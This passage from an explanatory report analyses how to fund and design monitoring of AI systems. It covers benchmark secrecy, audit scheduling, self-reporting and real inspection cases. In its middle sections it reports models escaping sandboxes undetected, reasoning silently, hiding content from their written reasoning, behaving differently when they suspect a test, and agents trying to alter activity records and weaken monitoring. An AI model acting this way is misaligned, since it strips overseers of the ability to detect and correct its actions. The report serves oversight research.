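The widening arises because Dave and colleagues assume that the withheld questions test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Clinical Reasoning mainly tests knowledge, but the benchmarks as a whole give more weight to reasoning, so the developers' models have become better at reasoning. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If the public test weights knowledge at 65 per cent and reasoning at 35 per cent, the model scores 0.57. If the withheld version weights knowledge at only 45 per cent, the score rises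 to 0.61, although the model is no more useful to a doctor.

When the withheld questions tested the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, which is close to chance, so secrecy alone did little in this simulation. The choice of other benchmarks also mattered. When the market started with an extra test of specialist knowledge, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never got worse in the rule-based runs. Instruction Following, however, got worse with every set of benchmarks tried.

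Developers hardly changed their behaviour in response to secrecy. In the rule-based runs, at least 93 per cent of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The developers' earlier reactions still affected the result, because they had spent the whole run building the abilities that the benchmarks rewarded. Applying the withheld weights to the developers' starting abilities would have predicted the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

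The simulation is limited evidence about real tests. The researchers chose the benchmarks' weights by hand and used a single number to represent memorised answers, practice on similar questions and deliberately harder questions. So the simulation can't show how much a real developer gains from seeing the questions in advance. Satisfaction also depends on whose needs count. Four of the 13 benchmarks switch between improving and getting worse when satisfaction is measured for customers who care mostly about safety.

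The simulation gives buyers of monitoring a reason to check what a secret test measures before paying for it. A hidden audit of a medical chatbot should test for the kinds of mistakes that hurt patients, weighted roughly by how much they matter to patients. Otherwise, it may reward the developer for being good at something other than avoiding that harm.

Even a well-chosen measure may stop working as developers adapt to it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, therefore recommends that major evaluation frameworks expire unless someone periodically shows that they still track the risk they were meant to measure. A benchmark may need replacing if every leading model suddenly does well on it with no matching improvement in real use. These reviews also cost money, and a payer who spends the whole budget on running the measure cannot check whether it still works.

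### When the developer shapes what the monitor sees

Issues in Science and Technology compares the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and changed how the car ran during them. The equipment that measured the emissions belonged to someone else and worked as usual, whereas a monitor that reads an AI model's written reasoning relies on a record that the model itself produces. The developer's choices about how to build and train the model affect how much of its thinking appears in that record.

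The record is becoming less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in the new models it tests before release. It published the results on 2 December and summarises them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

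AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. A model that can do this much thinking silently may not need to write down a short harmful plan before carrying it out.

AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported on a study by OpenAI and universities in which 13 models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. The two studies used different tests, so their scores are not comparable.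 Both gave the models explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, the models had to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for a newer model that AISI tested under the code name DERWENT.

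The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This suggests that a stronger sandbox helps both by stopping some attempts and by making the rest complicated enough for a monitor to notice.

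Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96 per cent of runs in one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. If a payer announces a monitor to deter the developer, the monitor could therefore have less reasoning to read.

Google DeepMind has itself acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases, the agents' reasoning showed openly what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

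AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse without intervention. A payer may therefore need to spend more to keep the same level of protection. In the example at the beginning, the monitor had 75 per cent recall, staff followed up half of its correct flags, and the detection probability was 30 per cent. If a new model brings recall down to 50 per cent, the detection probability falls to 20 per cent. Staff could restore it to 30 per cent by following up three-quarters of the flags instead of half. Because the flags include about 8,000 false alarms, staff would have to review nearly 50 per cent more flags than before.

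### How training can spoil a monitor

Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. When a monitor catches a model cheating on a task, the obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever the monitor flags it. This takes little extra work, because the monitor already exists and produces new examples every day.

But the model may respond by writing less about its cheating, as Bengio and colleagues warned, because leaving out a few sentences may take less adjustment than learning to solve the task honestly. The developer then can't use that monitor, or any other that relies on the same sentences, to tell whether the cheating has stopped.

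A developer can cause this damage by accident, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways. The software that grades a model's answers may also receive its reasoning, and so reward reasoning that looks good. Even if the grader receives only the answer, habits the model learns for answers may spread to its reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper's experiments concern another cause, rewards that do not match what the developer wants.

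A model's design can also make it harder to monitor. Looped language models pass text through the same layers several times before producing each word, so more of their computation doesn't appear in what they write. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro, a family of these models, with four, six and eight passes. On some tasks, more passes made it harder for a monitor to learn what it needed from the written reasoning. The length of the reasoning did not explain the change, so a developer can't assume that long reasoning gives its monitor enough information.

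In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined the ordinary steps of building a model. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Training with rewards or on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

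### Can developers pay to keep their models monitorable?

One reply is that developers can preserve monitorability, like any other feature, if they are willing to accept the tradeoffs. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that rejects a change to its algorithms that would make the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. The brief adds that other considerations may outweigh monitorability. For instance, some safety methods train the reasoning directly, and researchers may conclude that these methods are worth the loss of monitorability.

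Some precautions add little expense. A developer can keep the model's written reasoning away from the software that grades its answers. It can also keep one monitor out of training as an independent check on whether fewer flags mean less harm. The developer mainly gives up a quick way to get rid of flags, which was worth little if it only hid the problem.

Other losses are much harder to avoid. If models become harder to monitor because they think better, a developer can't undo that without making them think worse. Giving up a more efficient design could also send customers to a rival that adopted it. The sacrifice would be smaller if every developer made it, but no developer can arrange that alone.

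A developer may even save money by letting monitorability decline. The developer in the earlier example loses $10,000 for each detected harm and faces a detection probability of 30 per cent. It spends $1.10 million a year on mitigation, and 333 harms remain. If a new design halves the detection probability to 15 per cent, the developer's best response is to cut mitigation to $0.41 million, which lets harms rise to 667. Its expected penalties stay at $1 million because twice as many harms occur and each is half as likely to be detected. The developer therefore saves about $690,000 a year, before counting any improvement in the product.

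If each additional harm costs $10,000, other people lose about $3.3 million a year. Subtracting the developer's saving leaves a net loss of about $2.6 million, so the old design is better for society unless the new one's other benefits are worth more than that. The developer would choose the new design even if it had no other benefits. The reply works only if someone makes the developer pay for the decline in monitorability, perhaps through a contract that lets customers leave or pay less when it falls below an agreed level.

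Developers do have some reasons of their own to keep their monitors working. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough. If its monitors stopped working, the company would need another argument or have to restrict what its models may do. It would also lose an early warning of failures that could embarrass it.

So far, these reasons have not been strong enough to keep a less monitorable model off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports, the model was better at avoiding monitoring as well as at its work. OpenAI did measure the problem, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by AISI. One release doesn't show what OpenAI would do if monitorability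 fell more sharply, and the company may have judged that its other safeguards made up for the loss.

Measuring the decline is much cheaper than preventing it. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) took about 5,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, or $20,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. Testing a frontier model would cost more, because the models in these experiments had at most 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Monitors sometimes failed on tasks that the models could not do without written reasoning. Developers therefore can't rely on written reasoning to reveal a model's plans, even when the task requires that reasoning.

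Outsiders need to see such measurements too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring written reasoning requires, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. One condition is that a monitor that reads the reasoning does better than one that sees only actions. If that advantage shrinks from one model to the next, a deployer can stop paying for the reasoning monitor and spend the money on a stronger sandbox, or keep the new model away from tasks where an undetected failure would do serious damage.

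## How should a fixed monitoring budget be spread?

A fixed monitoring budget usually deters developers most when they know how often checks happen but can't predict the next one. Each check has to cover enough cases to support a conclusion, and part of the money should go to checking systems that look safe. A very small budget, however, may do more good if the funder announces where the checks will fall.

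### Announcing where the checks will fall

Suppose a developer has 12 products. Neglecting safety saves it $100,000 a year on each one, but it loses $300,000 if an auditor checks a product it has neglected. If the auditor can afford two checks and picks products at random, each product has a one in six chance of being checked. The expected penalty per product is then $50,000, which is less than the saving, so the developer neglects all 12. If the auditor instead announces which two products it will check, the developer takes care over those two.

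With five checks, keeping the choice of products secret works better. The expected penalty for each product rises to $125,000, so the developer takes care over all 12. If the choice were announced, the developer would take care over only the five being checked.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this reasoning to whether schools should tell pupils what a test will cover, using police and speeding drivers as a metaphor. Incentives have to be concentrated on people who find it hard to respond, so schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) summarises Lazear's conclusion as a rule that inspectors should be predictable when monitoring is very expensive and random otherwise.

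As a middle course, the auditor with two checks can name five products and secretly choose two of them to check. Each of the five then has a 40 per cent chance of a check and an expected penalty of $120,000, so two checks protect five products. The auditor should name the five that could do the most harm, because the developer now knows that it can neglect the other seven.

### Fixed dates or random ones

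A developer that expects an auditor every January can work hard in December and relax in February. Random visits prevent this, but some will come when there is little to learn, such as a week after the last one.

Varas and colleagues model a firm whose profits depend on its reputation for quality, and a regulator that pays for inspections to discover the true quality and then publishes it. The regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants to motivate the firm, and at regular intervals if it mainly wants information.

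A regulator that wants both should give each firm a "holiday" from inspections after each one, because quality has had little time to change. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool from which it draws at random. Suppose the holiday lasts three months, the regulator inspects 40 per cent of firms as soon as it ends, and each firm in the pool has a 10 per cent chance of an inspection every month. Firms in the pool then wait 10 months on average, so the average gap between inspections across all firms is 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 months.

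Firms still have a reason to work during the holiday if the quality they gain or lose lasts until inspections resume. Holidays therefore suit checks of a model's trained behavior better than checks of its filters. Retraining a model takes a while, but a developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon and switch it back on before the holiday ends.

Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator keeps its promise to inspect. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, study an inspector that can't commit to inspecting, and find that it can do no better than a fixed cycle. If the inspector misses a known date, the company notices at once and stops making an effort, so the inspector has a strong reason to turn up. With random dates, the company can't tell whether an inspection was skipped or none was due, and the inspector is tempted to save the money. An inspector that could commit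 would get the same effort more cheaply with random visits.

Fixed inspection cycles become very expensive when compliance can change quickly. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, shocks arrive at random, and each one can change whether the company complies. For an AI system, a shock might be a model update. If updates come once a year on average, there is a 61 per cent chance (e^−0.5) that none will arrive in the next six months, so an inspection at the end of that time will probably reveal today's neglect. If they come once a month on average, the chance is about 0.2 per cent (e^−6), and today's neglect has almost no effect on what the inspector finds. An annual audit on a known date is therefore a weak check on a system that changes every month, unless the auditor also reads logs from the rest of the year.

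Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. One body can choose the dates while another pays for the visits, as in German banking supervision, so the first saves no money by skipping one. An inspector that monitors many companies can also inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database covers more than 44,000 facilities that the agency inspected in the year to April 2021. This second approach suits deployers, who are numerous, better than frontier developers, who are too few for it to work well.

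An inspector can publish how often it will check without revealing when. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request. In the model, an auditor that discloses how intensively it will inspect gets more for its money than one that keeps this secret, because disclosure commits it to that level of inspection. In simulations based on real data, disclosure left both the auditor and the company better off.

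### How many cases each check needs

Frequent checks achieve little if each is too weak to prove anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure every six months for six years. It might be the share of harmful posts that the company removes, so a higher figure looks better. When the auditor checks a report it learns the true figure, but it allows for chance. It flags the report only if the gap between the reported and true figures exceeds

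1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Here *r* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases it is based on. If the company reports 50 per cent, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. The auditor can therefore detect a 5-point exaggeration with 1,000 cases but not with 100, and needs at least 385 to do so. Halving the margin always requires four times the number of cases.

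Burnat and Davidson test five reporting strategies against five audit policies. The auditor can check one report out of 12, every third report, or four reports chosen at random, with the dates published in advance. Under a fourth policy, the auditor checks every third report and flags any report that covers fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, escalation, the auditor schedules only two checks at first, but checks every later report after seeing a gap of more than 4 points.

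The table gives the average number of reports that get through before the auditor first flags one.

| What the company does | One check | Every third report | Four random reports, dates published | Every third report, minimum 500 cases | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: reports the figure from a year earlier | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift: adds 5 points every time | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
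| Cherry-pick: makes five estimates and reports the highest | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition: adds 5 points and uses 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Never flagged | Never flagged | Never flagged | 2 | Never flagged |
| OffAuditDrift: adds 5 points except when a check is due | Never flagged | Never flagged | Never flagged | Never flagged | Never flagged |

Each figure averages 30 runs, and a run without a flag counts as 12. The Attrition runs start from a true rate of 30 per cent, because the company uses this trick only when its true rate is below 40 per cent.

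A minimum sample size defeats Attrition because the company cannot widen the margin by reporting on fewer cases. But it also penalises honest companies that are small. A hospital whose chatbot handles 300 relevant cases in six months would fail every time. The auditor could let the hospital combine two periods into one report of 600 cases, but would then learn about problems later.

Escalation spends more of the budget on companies that look suspicious. Against Drift, it flags its first report later than checking every third report does, but it leaves only four exaggerated reports unchecked, compared with eight. It uses eight checks on a company that exaggerates and two on an honest one, whereas checking every third report uses four on every company. Escalation uses fewer checks overall as long as fewer than a third of companies exaggerate.

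Escalation wastes money against Attrition. The auditor sees the 5-point gap, becomes suspicious and checks all the remaining reports, but every gap still falls within the wide margin for 100 cases. The auditor would also need a minimum sample size to reach a finding.

Neither policy helps against a company that knows when the checks are due. Escalation does worse than regular checks here, because the company is honest at the two scheduled checks and exaggerates in the other ten reports. Keeping the dates private solves this problem. When Burnat and Davidson hid the four random dates, a company that exaggerated every time got an average of 1.3 reports through before a flag. A company that guessed four dates and was honest on those got 2.1 through, and the auditor flagged it in all 30 runs. The company escapes only if it guesses all four dates, which is unlikely because there are 495 ways to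 choose four reports out of 12.

An honest company's figures also vary by chance. A margin that wrongly flags such a company about 5 per cent of the time at each check will flag it at least once in four checks in about 17 to 20 per cent of runs. A stricter standard of proof cuts this to 4 to 6.5 per cent, but it raises the 3.1-point margin to 3.9 points. The wider margin still catches Drift, but under regular checks Cherry-pick gets 4.2 reports through instead of 2.7.

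The simulation shows which weakness each audit policy leaves open, but not which trick a real developer would choose or how common each trick is, because the simulated companies follow fixed scripts. They don't maximise profits or change their behaviour after being flagged.

Real auditors also have to estimate the true figure from a sample of their own. Suppose an auditor can pay experts to review 4,000 cases a year and has 40 products to watch, each with a reported rate near 50 per cent. It can review 100 cases from every product, or 800 from each of five products chosen at random. With 100 cases, it has about a 17 per cent chance of flagging a 5-point exaggeration, compared with 81 per cent for 800 cases. If four of the 40 products exaggerate, the results in an average year are:

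| | Exaggerated reports flagged | Honest reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases from each of 40 products | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| 800 cases from each of five products | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The broad plan catches more, but nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Those flags would be a poor basis for penalties, though they could be a good way to decide where to look next. The auditor could take small samples from every product, then larger ones where the first results look odd.

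### Looking only where harm has turned up before

Using past results to choose where to inspect can make inspectors much more productive. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's search for illegally divided homes. Inspectors who followed up complaints found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 per cent of cases. When the city used its data to choose the buildings, the share rose to more than 70 per cent.

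But an inspector learns only about the places it inspects. A product that looked safe last year gets no checks this year, so the inspector gets no new evidence of harm and the product still looks safe after it has changed. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so they could not have shown that those tests needed monitoring.

Che and colleagues model a system that switches unpredictably between high and low risk. Harm occurs only when risk is high, and the inspector discovers harm only by monitoring. Finding harm proves that risk is high, while monitoring and finding none makes high risk seem less likely. The paper compares an inspector that ignores these results with one that uses them to monitor whenever the harm it expects to stop immediately outweighs the cost of monitoring. In the long run, the inspector that uses the results does no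 better than the one that ignores them.

Suppose monitoring costs $10,000 a week and prevents $50,000 of harm a week when risk is high. Monitoring pays for itself immediately if the chance of high risk exceeds 20 per cent. If risk is high only 10 per cent of the time, an inspector that ignores the data never monitors and loses an average of $5,000 a week. An inspector that uses the data may start monitoring after a scare, but it stops once the estimated chance falls to 20 per cent. Without new evidence, the estimate then settles at 10 per cent and the inspector never starts again, so it also loses an average of $5,000 a week.

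If risk is high 40 per cent of the time, an inspector that ignores the data will monitor constantly, at $10,000 a week. An inspector that uses the data will monitor until a long quiet period lowers its estimate of the chance that risk is high to 20 per cent, and then monitor just often enough to keep the estimate there. At 20 per cent, a week without monitoring has an expected cost of 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000, the same as a week with it, so the inspector saves nothing by monitoring less.

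An inspector following the best policy also considers the value of what monitoring reveals. This inspector keeps monitoring at least part of the time even after the immediate benefit has fallen below the cost, because a catch would show that the risk had returned. This helps most when the risk is hard to judge. When the risk is clearly high or clearly low, all three inspectors do the same thing.

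The problem is smaller if users, victims or whistleblowers report some harms, because the inspector can learn from those reports that a neglected system has become dangerous. The simple targeting rule can then outperform ignoring the data. A complaints line could therefore make the rest of a monitoring budget more effective, although it won't help with harms that nobody notices.

An inspector that wants to learn also deters more violations, because it checks more often than immediate savings justify and people expect this. Heavier penalties become useful again too, whereas under the simpler rules they only lead the inspector to check less, as in the inspection game.

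This extra deterrence disappears if the people being watched can see the inspector's data, because they can work out when the inspector thinks risk is low. All three policies then produce the same losses. Many developers run the monitors on their own products and see all the results, so an outside auditor should keep its risk estimates private. It can still publish how many checks it has made. The model describes many people who each occasionally get a chance to break a rule, so it fits users or deployers better than a single large developer that can plan years ahead.

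Che and colleagues suggest that an inspector with several systems to watch give each one a priority score, called a Whittle index. The score is the highest price at which one more unit of monitoring on that system would still be worth buying, including the value of what it would reveal. The inspector monitors the system with the highest score. That system's score tends to fall if the inspector finds nothing and goes back up if the inspector catches something. The score of a neglected system can rise as old evidence becomes less reliable. The method is not always optimal, but under certain conditions it comes close when there are many systems.

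Few payers know enough to calculate such scores. It is simpler to set aside part of the budget for random checks. Suppose an auditor pays for 10,000 expert reviews a month, sends 8,000 to the products that look most dangerous and spreads the other 2,000 evenly over all 20 products, so that each gets 100 random reviews. If a new problem affects 1 per cent of a product's interactions, those reviews have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case within a month and a 95 per cent chance within three. A problem that affects 0.1 per cent would take about 30 months to reach 95 per cent, so this reserve is much too small to catch rare disasters.

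### Lower penalties for developers who come forward

The payer can also save on checks by persuading developers to report harm themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to do this without weakening deterrence. If someone who stays silent faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the payer should charge someone who reports

*r* = *p* × *F*

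or slightly less. (This *r* is a payment, unrelated to the reported rate above.) With a penalty of $100,000 and a 30 per cent chance of detection, the price of reporting is $30,000. Breaking the rule costs the same on average either way, so just as many companies break it, but those that do have no reason to hide it.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 deployers, 200 of which break a rule, and each inspection costs $5,000. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 300 deployers for $1.5 million. With self-reporting, the 200 violators report themselves, and the regulator inspects 30 per cent of the other 800 for $1.2 million. If it kept spending $1.5 million, it could inspect 37.5 per cent of those 800. The penalty for a self-reported violation could then rise to $37,500, which would deter more violations.

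The regulator also has to process the reports. In Kaplow and Shavell's formula, each report saves *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d*, where *c* is the cost of an inspection and *d* is the cost of handling a case and collecting the payment. If *d* is $1,000, the saving is $1,500 − $700 = $800 per report, or $160,000 for all 200. If *d* exceeds about $2,140, self-reporting costs more than it saves.

The savings also depend on how the monitoring works. Kaplow and Shavell contrast inspections of individual companies with police officers at the roadside. Even if some drivers confess to speeding, the police need about as many officers to catch the others. An automated monitor that reads every conversation is like the roadside police, because its computing bill stays the same however many harms the developer reports. Reports can still save reviewers work if they describe what happened and identify which flags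 belong to the same incident. The saving is greatest when the authority already knows about a harm but not who caused it, since one confession can end the investigation.

Early reports can also reduce the harm. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, which is easier to contain if someone reports it quickly. Achim and Knoepfle find that the discount should be larger for early reports, because a company that knows the date of the next inspection may otherwise wait and hope to fix the problem first. In their model, inspections also pause while a company admits it is breaking the rules, since the inspector would learn nothing new. The company keeps paying a fine until it complies again.

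Some developers will stay silent even with a discount. They may underestimate the chance of detection, or not know that their system has done any harm. Others may know that their own chance of detection is unusually low. If the average chance of detection is 30 per cent but a certain harm occurs where there is no monitoring, the developer's expected penalty for silence is close to zero, and it won't pay $30,000 to report. Self-reporting is therefore least useful for discovering the harms that monitoring misses.

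A price of exactly *pF* also gives developers no reason to search for harms they don't know about. Suppose finding one costs the developer $5,000. If it searches and reports, it pays $35,000, compared with an expected $30,000 if it never looks. The payer would have to lower the price of reporting to $25,000 to make searching worthwhile, which would reduce deterrence.

Self-reporting still depends on inspections. If a regulator relies on reports and lets the chance of detection fall from 30 to 3 per cent, a developer will pay no more than $3,000 to report, and breaking the rule will cost the developer little. Achim and Knoepfle describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly trusted manufacturers to certify their own aircraft in order to save money. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and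 congressional investigators largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

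## What have companies done when they were measured?

Some companies reduced the harm when someone measured it. Others cleaned up only where or when they expected a check, and some hid what they were doing. The outcome often depended on whether companies could predict the check and on who paid the inspector. The strongest evidence comes from studies of fish markets, factories and air monitors, in which researchers could compare many sites and had a second way to find out what was happening. The evidence from AI is more limited, and some of it is old.

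### Naming companies with high error rates

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named the companies and published their error rates by gender and skin colour. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three again and added Amazon and Kairos.

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini report that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. If a named company had started at Amazon's rate and improved by as much as the others did, its rate would have ended up between 1 and 14 per cent.

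This looks like mitigation. The audit gave the companies a specific fault to fix and their customers an easy way to compare them. The breakdown by group mattered because customers who saw only Amazon's overall error rate of 8.7 per cent would not have known that its software failed on nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

The comparison is weak evidence at best, because it covers only five companies and the named ones were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results, so they may have been improving too. The follow-up reused the original audit's photographs, so the named companies may have improved more on those faces than on the ones their customers photograph, which would be partly proxy compliance.

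These older results concern small, single-purpose programs, which a company could fix by retraining one classifier. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single error rate to publish. Even for single-purpose programs, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that people still struggled to understand what such audits achieve in the real world.

### Scoring developers on what they disclose

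Since 2023, a group led from Stanford University has scored developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, on how much they disclose about those models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says the index is meant both to measure how open developers are and to make them more open. The index therefore tests whether a public score changes how developers behave.

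At first, measurement seemed to make companies more transparent. Their average transparency score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. But it fell to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Part of the 18-point drop may come from a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) introduced new indicators and covered a different set of companies, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects less openness. Poor cooperation does not fully explain it either. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six for which the researchers had to write one. Meta was among the seven, so its low score is unlikely to be due to researchers overlooking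 things it had published.

Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on incentives across the industry. But customers may have some influence. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the other nine, and averaged about five times as many points on questions about what goes into a model, such as its training data. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, much as customers in Tsoy's model pay more for safety that saves them money. With only four such companies, though, the cause could easily be something else.

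A developer can raise its score on the index by publishing more documents without making its model less harmful, so the improvement in 2024 is not evidence that developers reduced harm. Disclosure is still worth having because it can help other people find harm. But the index carries no penalty, so a developer that publishes less next year loses only some points and perhaps some goodwill.

### A law that employers could ignore

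New York City's Local Law 144 carries penalties. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 of them, or less than 5 per cent, had posted audits. Many of the others may have obeyed the law, because it covers only certain tools and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law.

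The city could not reliably tell which companies were complying either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

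If all 17 were real violations, the city caught about 6 per cent of them. An employer that weighed only costs would then pay for a $20,000 audit only if the penalty for skipping it was more than about $340,000.

The city had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. This gives employers an incentive to post nothing, because an unflattering audit invites questions and an employer that posts no audit is hard to find. Posting nothing has the same effect as concealment but takes no effort, and it worked because the city relied on evidence that employers supplied. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve. In January 2026, DLA Piper was advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

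### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' habits

Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and badly overfished fish, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment, run with the national fisheries service for the 2015 ban, that randomly varied inspections across 106 groups of vendors. Each group moves between several street markets during the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on changing days. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent people posing as customers on about 900 visits to try to buy hake.

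Hake sales fell during the month, even in markets without inspections. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by a further 19 percentage points, while predictable ones reduced it by a further 6, which could be due to chance.

The shoppers found that this was because some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to anyone who asked, while others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen fish too, but inspectors tended to let it pass. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of September, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were.

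An inspection therefore made a fine seem more likely to a vendor, but it also showed her what inspectors look for. Suppose selling hake earns her an extra $30 a day and she expects an inspection one day in four. Selling openly costs her $50 a day in expected fines, so she stops. Then suppose she learns to hide the fish in a way that avoids the fine 60 per cent of the time but costs her $5 a day in lost business. Her expected fines fall to $20 a day, so she makes $5 a day by selling hake again.

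This may be why extra inspections did not help. One visit a week reduced sales by 16 percentage points, while two visits a week reduced them by 7. The difference could also be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model predicts that frequent visits would eventually work better, once vendors had nothing left to learn. The experiment lasted only a month, and the shoppers could record whether a stall had hake but not how much it sold.

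| Policy | Cost of the programme | Hake saved | Cost per fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | $62,900 | 4,800 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | $69,200 | 15,400 | $4.51 |
| Information for consumers | $16,200 | 3,300 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections cost 10 per cent more than predictable ones, because inspectors had to be available on more days, but they saved about three times as many fish. These estimates are rough, especially for predictable inspections, which may have had no effect.

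The last row of the table describes a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking people not to eat hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 points, and the shoppers found no hiding or freezing in markets that had only the campaign. Hiding fish doesn't help a vendor whose customers no longer want it. The government chose to expand the campaign instead of the inspections, partly because it expected vendors to keep finding new ways around inspectors.

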